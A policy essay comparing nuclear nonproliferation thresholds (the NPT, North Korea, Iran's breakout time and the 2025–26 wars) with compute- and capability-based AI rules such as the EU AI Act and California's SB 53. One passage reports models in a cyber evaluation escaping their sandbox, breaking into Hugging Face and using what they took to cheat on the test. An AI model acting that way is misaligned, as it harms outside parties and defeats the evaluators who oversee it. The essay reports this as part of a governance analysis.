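The NPT lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else, only because they tested early enough. India's government has called this nuclear apartheid. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed it, and 21 countries abstained, including India, Brazil and France, according to the IAEA. The treaty also requires inspections only in non-nuclear states.

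Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was supposed to make the inequality temporary, but it has no deadline. Non-nuclear states also gave up their best means of pressure in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. The first draft at the 2026 conference stated that this extension did not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely, but the final draft left that statement out.

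Defenders of the NPT reply that it did not create the inequality, because five countries already had the bomb in 1968. Admitting more would have made the rules fairer but the world more dangerous. A non-nuclear state benefits when its local rivals don't have the bomb either, whatever the superpowers do. This is a good argument for joining the treaty, but it doesn't excuse the five from their own obligations under it.

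The five recognised nuclear states can point to some progress, since the world total has fallen from about 70,000 warheads to about 12,200. Most of the reduction came after the end of the Cold War, and it is hard to say how much Article VI contributed. The five are now modernising their arsenals, and China is expanding its own. In 2017, a majority of the world's countries adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. It applies the same fixed limit of zero to leaders and newcomers, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

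There is little sign that the unfairness has led countries to build a bomb in protest at the leaders' arsenals. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, when American and Russian stockpiles had been shrinking for more than a decade. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear-weapon states after the 2026 conference that they were wrong to expect others to keep their promises if they did not keep their own.

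The resentment has had clearer effects on inspections. The IAEA's 1997 additional protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting any such additions to the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament.

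## North Korea and Iran: enforcing a fixed threshold

The NPT bars its non-nuclear members from having even one bomb, but other governments have to stop a country that still wants one. They failed with North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006 and now has about 60 warheads. Iran has no known nuclear weapon, and the United States and Israel have fought two wars against it since June 2025, partly to stop it from getting one. In both cases, the world's strongest countries worried about a bomb that would have been crude by their standards.

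### The 1994 agreement and its collapse

When IAEA inspectors first checked North Korea's plutonium in 1992, they found signs that the country had separated more than it had declared. American intelligence thought North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs. In the spring of 1994 North Korean operators unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for roughly five more bombs. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site. But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and American commanders expected a war to cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days.

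Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium separation plant under inspection, and stopped work on two larger reactors. In return, it was to receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until an international consortium had built it two power reactors less suited to making bomb material.

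The CIA later estimated that the two unfinished reactors could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, or 34 of the IAEA's significant quantities. North Korea never completed either reactor, which was probably the agreement's most lasting achievement.

The freeze did not cover every route to a bomb. North Korea had bought centrifuge technology from Khan, and in October 2002 American officials accused it of running a secret enrichment programme. The United States and its partners then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, withdrew from the NPT the next month and began extracting plutonium from the 8,000 rods. The Agreed Framework had left the rods in North Korea under seal, so the country could resume where it had stopped in 1994.

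Critics of the decision to confront North Korea over enrichment point out that plutonium was the faster route to a bomb. North Korea's first bomb used plutonium that the freeze had kept out of use, whereas the country did not show an enrichment plant to foreign visitors until 2010. Defenders of the Bush administration reply that a government already cheating on enrichment would eventually have built a bomb that way, while American oil kept its power stations running. Both may be right, but the lack of an American plan for the plutonium once the freeze ended is hard to defend.

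### From a fizzle to a hydrogen bomb

North Korea told China to expect about four kilotons from its first test, on 9 October 2006, but the explosion released less than one. The table gives rough yield estimates for all six tests up to 2017 and applies the two-thirds rule to them. Outside analysts derived these estimates mostly from seismic signals.

| Test | Estimated yield in kilotons | Blast area relative to Hiroshima |
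|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | under 1 | under 0.2 |
| May 2009 | 2–5 | 0.3–0.5 |
| February 2013 | 6–16 | 0.5–1.0 |
| January 2016 | 7–10 | 0.6–0.8 |
| September 2016 | 10–25 | 0.8–1.4 |
| September 2017 | 100–250 | 3.5–6.5 |

North Korea called the last of these a hydrogen bomb, and the yield is consistent with that, though a large fission bomb with some fusion fuel could also have produced it. That year, North Korea also tested missiles with enough range to reach the American mainland.

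Other governments reacted before North Korea had a better bomb. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the failed first test. Four months later North Korea promised to shut down Yongbyon again in exchange for fuel, and in 2008 the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, but that deal collapsed too.

### What the arsenal changed

Nuclear weapons may not be the main reason North Korea has avoided attack. The United States decided against attacking in 1994, when the North had at most one or two weapons and perhaps none. South Korea held back in 1983, after North Korean agents killed several of its ministers with a bomb in Rangoon. In 2010 the North sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and shelled an island, and the South's military response was again limited. Artillery within range of Seoul, and China next door, were enough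 to explain the restraint before the North's first nuclear test in 2006 and may explain much of it since.

The bomb did change what an attack could achieve. In 1994 air strikes on one site would have destroyed nearly all of North Korea's capacity to make plutonium. An attacker now has to find finished weapons. Suppose a first strike destroys each weapon with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N weapons survives is

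1 − 0.9^N.

For one weapon this is 10 per cent, for six it is 47 per cent, and for 60 it is 99.8 per cent. So the first half-dozen bombs, the crude ones, took the attacker's risk from nothing to about even, and the next 54 could add only the other half. (Real weapons don't survive independently, since an attacker who finds one storage site may find everything in it.)

The arsenal's effect on diplomacy is less clear. In 2018 Donald Trump became the first sitting American president to meet a North Korean leader, a few months after the missile tests. But Bill Clinton had considered visiting North Korea in 2000, six years before its first nuclear test. Trump's summits did not bring North Korea relief from sanctions, and the United States still refuses to recognise it as a nuclear state.

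In 2025 and 2026 the United States bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but did not attack North Korea, which had about 60. North Korean officials also like to cite Libya, which gave up its programme in 2003. When Western aircraft attacked Libya in 2011, the North Korean foreign ministry said that disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. The comparison with Iran is imperfect, because North Korea also has its artillery, an old alliance with China and, since 2024, a defence treaty with Russia, whereas Israel had badly weakened Iran's main ally, Hezbollah, in the year before the first war. But the comparison is easy to remember, and it doesn't have to be exact to matter to a government deciding whether to build a bomb.

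### Breakout time and the 2015 agreement

Iran also bought centrifuges from Khan, and the IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. It denies this. Since then the argument has mostly been about how close to a bomb Iran may come, and negotiators have measured closeness by breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. If W is the enrichment work that remains to be done and C is the work that a country's centrifuges can do in a month, then breakout time in months is

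B = W / C.

A government that wants Iran further from a bomb can raise W by shrinking Iran's stock of enriched uranium and lowering its enrichment level, or reduce C by removing centrifuges.

The agreement that Iran signed in 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China did both. For 15 years, it capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and the stockpile of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. It also cut the number of installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, which alone would triple B. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, so it could not break a seal and carry on as North Korea had. American officials estimated that breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year.

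B is not the time to a bomb. It covers only the material, or m in the notation used for Pakistan, and Iran would still need the further time a to make a weapon. Estimates of a run from several months for a crude device to a year or more for a missile warhead. The negotiators concentrated on B because inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but can't easily see a few dozen people working on a design. Other governments also need time to notice a breakout and to do something about it, so they can enforce the line only if

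B > time to notice + time to respond.

The agreement met this condition comfortably, since Iran's breakout time was a year and inspectors were at the plants almost daily. Critics objected that the limits would expire, some of them after ten years, and that Iran could then shorten its breakout time with the world's consent. The objection was fair, but the agreement broke down before those limits expired. Trump withdrew from it in 2018, while Iran was still complying, and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

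### Four years just short of a weapon

Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021. Most of the enrichment work comes in the early stages, so 60 per cent is a short step from weapon grade. Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power station, runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. The table shows how the 60 per cent stock grew, according to the IAEA, and how many significant quantities (25 kilograms of uranium-235 each) it contained.

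| Date | Uranium enriched to 60% (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 17.7 | 0.4 |
| October 2022 | 62.3 | 1.5 |
| October 2023 | 128.3 | 3.1 |
| October 2024 | 182.3 | 4.4 |
| February 2025 | 274.8 | 6.6 |
| May 2025 | 408.6 | 9.8 |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 | 10.6 |

By 2024 American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in one or two weeks. This breakout time was shorter than the one-month interval at which IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify highly enriched uranium. Inspectors visited the plants more often than that, but a week or two leaves little time for any response except a military one.

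As far as anyone has shown, Iran did not build a bomb. Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace* repeats a CBS News report that American intelligence agencies judged Iran to have sought the threshold of a weapon rather than the weapon itself. Israeli intelligence disagreed. At the threshold, Iran could offer to step back in exchange for sanctions relief and could hope that enemies would hesitate to provoke it.

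Physics may fix the danger threshold T, but a government that wants to stop a country below T has to choose an earlier point at which to act, and governments have chosen very different ones. The NPT forbids making a weapon and does not mention enrichment levels. At the United Nations in 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a cartoon bomb to mark the point where Iran would have enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent for one weapon. Iran then kept its stock of that material below the limit. By 2022 it had more than one weapon's worth of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far beyond Netanyahu's line, but Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants until 2025. The 2015 agreement in effect set the line at a year's breakout time. Trump has at times demanded no enrichment at all. North Korea's position was also ambiguous for at least twelve years before its first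 test in 2006, because it may already have had enough plutonium for a bomb.

A threshold set early on the path to a weapon gives more warning, but it forbids activities that a country may have a legal right to pursue, so the country has more reason to resist. Setting the threshold later makes it easier to justify but leaves less time to respond. Both sides in the Iranian dispute had faced this trade-off for two decades when Israel decided to act.

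### The wars of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing that day and the visit never took place. The United States joined the war on 22 June, attacking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The war lasted twelve days and destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working.

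The second war began on 28 February 2026, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials on the first day. Trump's aims went well beyond the nuclear programme. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) lists destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities among them, as well as ensuring that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon.

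In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out its nuclear terms. Iran reaffirmed that it would never procure or develop nuclear weapons, a promise it had already made in the NPT. It also agreed to settle what would happen to its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. The United States agreed to end all its sanctions. Earlier press reports had mentioned a halt to enrichment for 15 to 20 years, but the memorandum left enrichment to a final agreement, to be negotiated within 60 days. Analysts quoted by Hussain (2026), in *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one*, saw in the memorandum the old exchange of nuclear limits for sanctions relief.

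Even the timing of inspections was in dispute. IAEA head Rafael Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, while Iran insisted they could come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed in early July, and the 60 days ran out in August. The two countries were still exchanging attacks in the Gulf at the end of November.

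### What inspectors no longer know

In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA says it has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025 and cannot verify the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency's finding that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The agency is admitting that it would not know if Iran had moved the uranium to a weapons programme, rather than accusing Iran of having done so.

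The plant at Isfahan is a worse gap in the agency's knowledge. It was never on the list of Iran's known plants, which are in ruins. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network there that was among the targets in 2025, but the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

According to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is publicly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, but will resume its obligations when conditions permit. It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. The fear that inspectors' findings could help someone choose targets is not absurd in a country that has just been bombed, though a government with something to hide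 could also use it as an excuse.

The IAEA suggested gradual steps for its inspectors' return. Its board had already referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and told the board that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the previous quarter the inspectors had inspected only Bushehr, which the strikes had not damaged.

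### Did force buy time?

The case for the strikes begins with Iran's breakout time, which in June 2025 was a week or two and falling despite negotiations. The bombing removed most of Iran's known enrichment capacity in twelve days, and Iran has not tested a weapon in the year and a half since. Israel could also cite Syria, which never rebuilt the secret reactor that Israeli aircraft destroyed in 2007.

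The absence of a test is weak evidence that the strikes worked, though. If American intelligence was right that Iran wanted to stay at the threshold, Iran probably wouldn't have a bomb by now even without the strikes. Syria is also only one of the precedents. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret programme, which failed for reasons unrelated to the bombing.

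The strikes raised B because Iran lost its plants, but they also lengthened the time needed to notice a breakout, which has no obvious upper limit without inspectors. No one can now calculate B with much confidence either. If Iran can still reach its 60 per cent uranium, W is small, so a plant much smaller than those at Natanz and Fordow could finish the work, and a small centrifuge plant is hard to find. Grossi acknowledged in August that Iran keeps "many capabilities" (Gardenswartz, 2026, *Nuclear watchdog chief warns Iran maintains ‘many capabilities’*). The following month Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a site that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

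The inspection system was already imperfect when bombing ended it. Iran had reduced the inspectors' access in 2021 and removed some of their cameras in 2022, so for years they had been unable to track how many centrifuges it was making. But until June 2025 they could still tell how much uranium enriched to 60 per cent Iran had, to the nearest hundred grams.

It is harder to establish whether the wars made Iran want a bomb more. One reason to think they did is that a country attacked despite stopping at the threshold learns that stopping there does not protect it. The strikes also killed the leader who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. But the new leadership agreed to the June pledge not to build one, and it may fear that trying would bring a heavier attack. American intelligence concluded in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according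 to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026), but that does not establish what Iran has decided about weapons. There is still no public evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb, though with no inspectors at the sites that matter, there might be none even if it had.

### The price of enforcement

By November the Pentagon had told Congress that the second war had cost at least $48.3 billion, not counting repairs to damaged American bases. Counts of the dead in Iran range from about 3,400 to 7,650, and thousands more have died elsewhere in the region, mostly in Lebanon and Yemen. In mid-November, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed to much of the world's oil trade, was still about 65 per cent below its pre-war level. American forces used roughly two-thirds of their Patriot interceptors in the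 first five months, which leaves fewer for any other war.

The war had other aims, so not all of this cost should be attributed to nonproliferation. Still, it far exceeds what the United States spent on the Agreed Framework, which was about $400 million over a decade, mostly for fuel oil. The Iran war has cost more than fifty times as much in nine months, even after adjusting for inflation. The Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium program for eight years before the agreement failed. The war has destroyed a great deal of equipment, but Iran's uranium is still unaccounted for.

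Relative military advantage affected how difficult and risky it was to enforce the threshold, but not how dangerous a nuclear weapon was. The United States could bomb Iran because its aircraft and missiles were much better than Iran's defences. That lead did not stop cheap Iranian drones from hitting American bases and tankers, and in 1994 an even greater lead could not have protected Seoul from North Korea's old artillery.

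How these wars look in a few years may depend on where the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium are. If inspectors find all of it under the rubble at Isfahan, the strikes will have delayed Iran by the time it takes to rebuild its plants. If some of it is at an uninspected site, Iran could be closer to a bomb than the damage suggests, and other governments would be less likely to notice than they were on 12 June 2025.

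## AI rules: limits on the frontier and limits on a capability

Inspectors in Iran could measure enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, so most legislators have chosen to measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some have added the developer's revenue, which is also a measure of size. Companies' own safety frameworks instead set thresholds based on what a model can do.

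| Rule | What brings a model or developer under it | Type of target |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Frontier |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 version | Training compute above 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or distillation from such a model at a cost above $5 million | Frontier, plus some smaller models |
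| New York's RAISE Act, March 2026 version | Same as California | Frontier |
| US federal access before release | Criteria not public | Unclear |
| Company safety frameworks | Abilities that each company defines | Fixed capability |

### What the laws cover

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The Commission's text of *Recital 111*, which explains the article, defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this standard is relative, read literally it would let a model leave the category when its competitors improved, even though it could still do everything it could before.

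The Commission can also designate a model below the compute line if its abilities or impact are equivalent. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it weighs factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This is the best route in the law for dealing with a small but dangerous model, although the Commission still compares the model with the leading ones. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

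California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that they wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. They acknowledged that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state might then need another law. The statute therefore includes, in effect, the same qualification as Pilz, Heim and Brown's "at least for a time."

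SB 53 does set one absolute threshold, which doesn't change as the frontier advances. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. But the definition covers only harm to which a frontier model contributes, so the same harm involving only a smaller model would fall outside it. Developers don't have to report incidents involving smaller models, though the law encourages them to. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, a state agency must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model so that it still applies to models at the frontier.

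The first version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to covering trailing models. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered some models made by knowledge distillation, which means using a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The clause applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, so a start-up that distilled a single model for $6 million would have been exempt. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version dropped the clause, along with a ban on deploying frontier models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The changes make it easier for companies to comply with both New York's and California's laws, but they also removed the only provision in either law aimed at the transfer of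 abilities from large models to small ones.

The federal government's arrangements are harder to classify. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials apply a fixed test of ability or look at whatever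 is most capable at the time.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily. A company might, for example, require stronger safeguards once a model can give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon. That threshold is a fixed-capability target in Toner's sense, because it doesn't depend on how much compute was used to train the model or on what rival models can do.

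California's law makes a company comply with its own framework, but the company chooses the capability thresholds and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company with $400 million in revenue can train a model above 10^26 operations without writing a framework at all. California has in effect put a capability threshold inside a frontier threshold, since developers must look for dangerous abilities only in models trained with enough computation to cross the frontier threshold.

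### Why a fixed compute number is not a fixed danger threshold

Compute has advantages as a legal trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it more easily than they can check a model's capabilities. SB 53 requires the state agency to consider early warning, simplicity and outside verification, among other factors, when it reviews the definitions.

The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Let C be the training compute and A(t) the efficiency of the best methods at time t, so that a model's ability depends roughly on the product A(t) × C. If a dangerous ability requires this product to reach some level E, the compute needed for it is

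C(t) = E / A(t),

which falls as methods improve.

Suppose the ability takes 10^26 operations when a legislature adopts that number as its threshold, and that efficiency doubles every year (an invented rate). The ability would take 2.5 × 10^25 operations after two years and about 6 × 10^24 after four, which is below even the European threshold. A developer could then build the model the legislators had worried about without having to tell anyone.

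The legislature would have to halve its compute threshold every year to keep covering the same capability, but raise it to keep covering only the frontier. If the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples each year, a threshold that tracks it will reach 2.6 × 10^28 operations after four years, about 4,000 times what the dangerous capability will then require.

The AI Act doesn't settle which of these the Commission should do. It requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch an ability. But more efficient hardware lets more companies afford any given amount of computing, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to catch only the leaders.

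The known political pressure has been to raise the EU's compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by the following spring tens of models were about to pass 10^25 operations and the Commission had still not committed to a change. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

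The European compute threshold is outdated as a way of identifying frontier models, as critics say. But for marking a fixed level of danger, a constant number is better than one that rises as training runs grow, because a rising number would eventually exempt models that were once covered. The constant number still misses models that reach the same ability with less compute, and it includes large models that aren't dangerous. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that owners of large models can contest the presumption that their models belong in the category by providing evidence of what the models can do. Companies have no similar reason to volunteer evidence that a small model belongs there, so the Commission and its scientific panel have to find those models themselves.

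Both state laws partly close the gap by counting the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so extra training can put a model above the threshold. They don't count the computation used to produce each answer, which let Qwen3-4B catch up with larger reasoning models.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI regulators because eighty years of progress in physics have not made it possible to build a bomb from a thousandth of the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium.

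### Does AI have anything like a first nuclear test?

A nuclear test is easy to detect and date, so the NPT could use one to define a nuclear-weapon state. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has no comparable event. A state either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and they think even the oldest and least sophisticated weapon has monumental implications for international politics. The value of AI, by contrast, varies continuously with how well a system performs.

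The contrast is slightly overstated. North Korea's status was ambiguous for years before its first test, and Israel has an arsenal but no acknowledged test. A test proves to everyone else that a country has crossed the threshold, but the crossing can be slow and hidden. Horowitz and Kahn are also writing about strategic value, and danger can have a threshold even when value increases gradually. For example, a model may become steadily more useful to programmers and at some point become good enough to break into a particular power company.

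The nearest thing to a test so far may be an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, which Carter Musheno describes in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Models taking an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The incident showed that AI models could carry out a serious intrusion on their own.

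Even so, the incident does not mark a threshold as the Soviet test did. Two months earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months. A slightly weaker model could presumably have managed part of the same attack. Success against one company also does not imply that a model could cause a catastrophe, since nothing in Musheno's account suggests damage on the scale of California's billion-dollar threshold.

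Progress also varies by field. Musheno thinks that cyber abilities arrived early because cyber operations take place entirely online and because training favours skills whose results are easy to check, such as coding. Biology still requires materials and laboratory work. AI can produce propaganda in any quantity, but political influence also requires an audience. There could therefore be a first test for each kind of harm, but probably not for AI as a whole.

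### One model, many users

Musheno measures danger by starting with the person who wants to do harm. He calls the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor a gate, and the actor's resources and skills a ladder. Every actor already has some rungs, and AI can add more by supplying information, writing code or finding out why something failed. But explaining uranium enrichment to someone doesn't give them the centrifuges they need to do it.

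His picture can be made more exact. Suppose that a certain harm takes several ingredients, such as knowledge, practical skill and materials. For each ingredient j, let R_j be the amount required, u_j the amount the user already has, and q_j the amount that a model supplies. The harm is feasible only if

u_j + q_j ≥ R_j for every j.

A model that supplies no materials can't help a person who has none, however much else it knows. Simply adding the model's contribution to the user's overstates what a novice can do, since an expert can make better use of the same advice. The user needs AI to make up the shortfall, R_j − u_j. The requirement R_j may be as fixed as the physics of fission, but the shortfall is small for a state laboratory and large for a novice, so the AI capability needed for a catastrophe differs between them.

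A technology that improves continuously can still have thresholds, because each user becomes able to do a given harm at some level of model capability. That level differs between users, so the number of people who could do the harm rises gradually as models improve. A regulator can define a danger threshold for AI by naming both the harm and the user, such as a novice without a laboratory or a trained biologist with one. Someone then has to decide how many people with that ability are too many, which no experiment can settle.

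In biology, the answer depends heavily on what the testers measure. In one study that Musheno cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so the increase in the success rate depends on how many people succeeded without AI. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three would have succeeded with AI. If half had succeeded without AI, about four in five would have succeeded with it.

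A later trial of practical laboratory work, with 153 participants, found no significant effect of AI on completing several stages. It used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026, and it was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect. The two results are compatible if the novices lacked both a protocol and laboratory skill, and the models mainly supplied the protocol.

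Experts lack different things from non-experts. In August 2026 researchers reported using AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. Musheno regards this as a new capability, but only for people who already have most of the others they need. The team had expertise, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening.

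Musheno wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to coordinate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. These tests would be far more informative than a compute number, but they need a fixed baseline. He proposes comparing a new model with the tools an actor already has, which include last year's models, so each release might add little while the total became large. Ten releases that each raised an attacker's chance of success by 15 per cent would together multiply it by four. SB 53 avoids this problem, perhaps by accident, because it in effect compares a model with a world that has no foundation models, the broad kind of AI model that the law covers. It excludes information that the public can get elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model.

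The lawyer Kevin Frazier starts from a similar point in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He would concentrate regulation on "threshold-crossing capabilities", which let malicious people do things that used to be impossible or open only to a few well-resourced actors. He accepts that people may reasonably disagree about borderline cases, such as whether AI's ability to infer an illness from someone's search history is a new threat to privacy or a worse version of an old one. He therefore offers his idea as a guide to where attention should go. That is sensible, but a regulator will need a firmer standard to fine a company.

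Test results also vary with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the tester's skill, and safe tests can't fully reproduce a real attack. The AI Act states that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better after its release. These uncertainties are a reason to set a capability threshold well below the catastrophic level, although, as with Iran, a lower threshold also restricts more activity that is harmless.

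### The general-purpose objection

Horowitz and Kahn think the deeper mistake is to treat AI as a weapon at all. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, while the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is the bomb. AI might help a country build weapons of mass destruction, but so would more physics PhDs, and governments don't regulate advanced degrees as weapons. AI also lacks an ingredient that a few suppliers can withhold. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

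In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) points out that a president who launches nuclear weapons kills people directly, whereas the head of an AI company releases a model and the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear counterpart to releasing a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability" to the public. She does find the comparison helpful in one respect, because in both cases a single person can make a decision that affects millions.

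A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that nuclear technology has clear lines between peaceful and military use, while AI does not. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. Japan's stock of civilian plutonium suggests that the nuclear distinction is less clear than the article claims, but the distinction in AI is less clear still, because the ability to find flaws in a program is equally useful for repairing them and for exploiting them.

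These are good reasons not to copy the IAEA, but much weaker reasons to doubt that some AI dangers have a fixed threshold. A technology with many uses can still become good enough for one terrible use. The comparison with PhDs holds where expertise is only one of several things in short supply, as with nuclear weapons, but it fails for cyberattacks, since the models that broke into Hugging Face carried out much of the attack by themselves.

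Limits on AI are more disruptive to enforce than limits on bomb-grade uranium because AI models are general-purpose. A power company loses almost nothing by giving up bomb-grade uranium, but withdrawing a capable AI model takes it away from everyone who uses it for ordinary work. A rule that restricts a particular ability, or checks who is using it, would do less damage than one that restricts the whole model.

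The objection is at least as much a problem for proposals to control only the frontier. Horowitz and Kahn point out that open models just behind the leaders may be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. If they are, controlling a few leading companies will not limit those uses. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI's effect binary too, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

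### What the comparison can still teach

Hatz is more favourable to the nuclear comparison. She reviewed 43 works and found that researchers often use it for purposes that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. Some borrow concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers' ability to attack each other's AI infrastructure deters them from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Others look for warnings, or use early plans for international control of atomic energy to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously.

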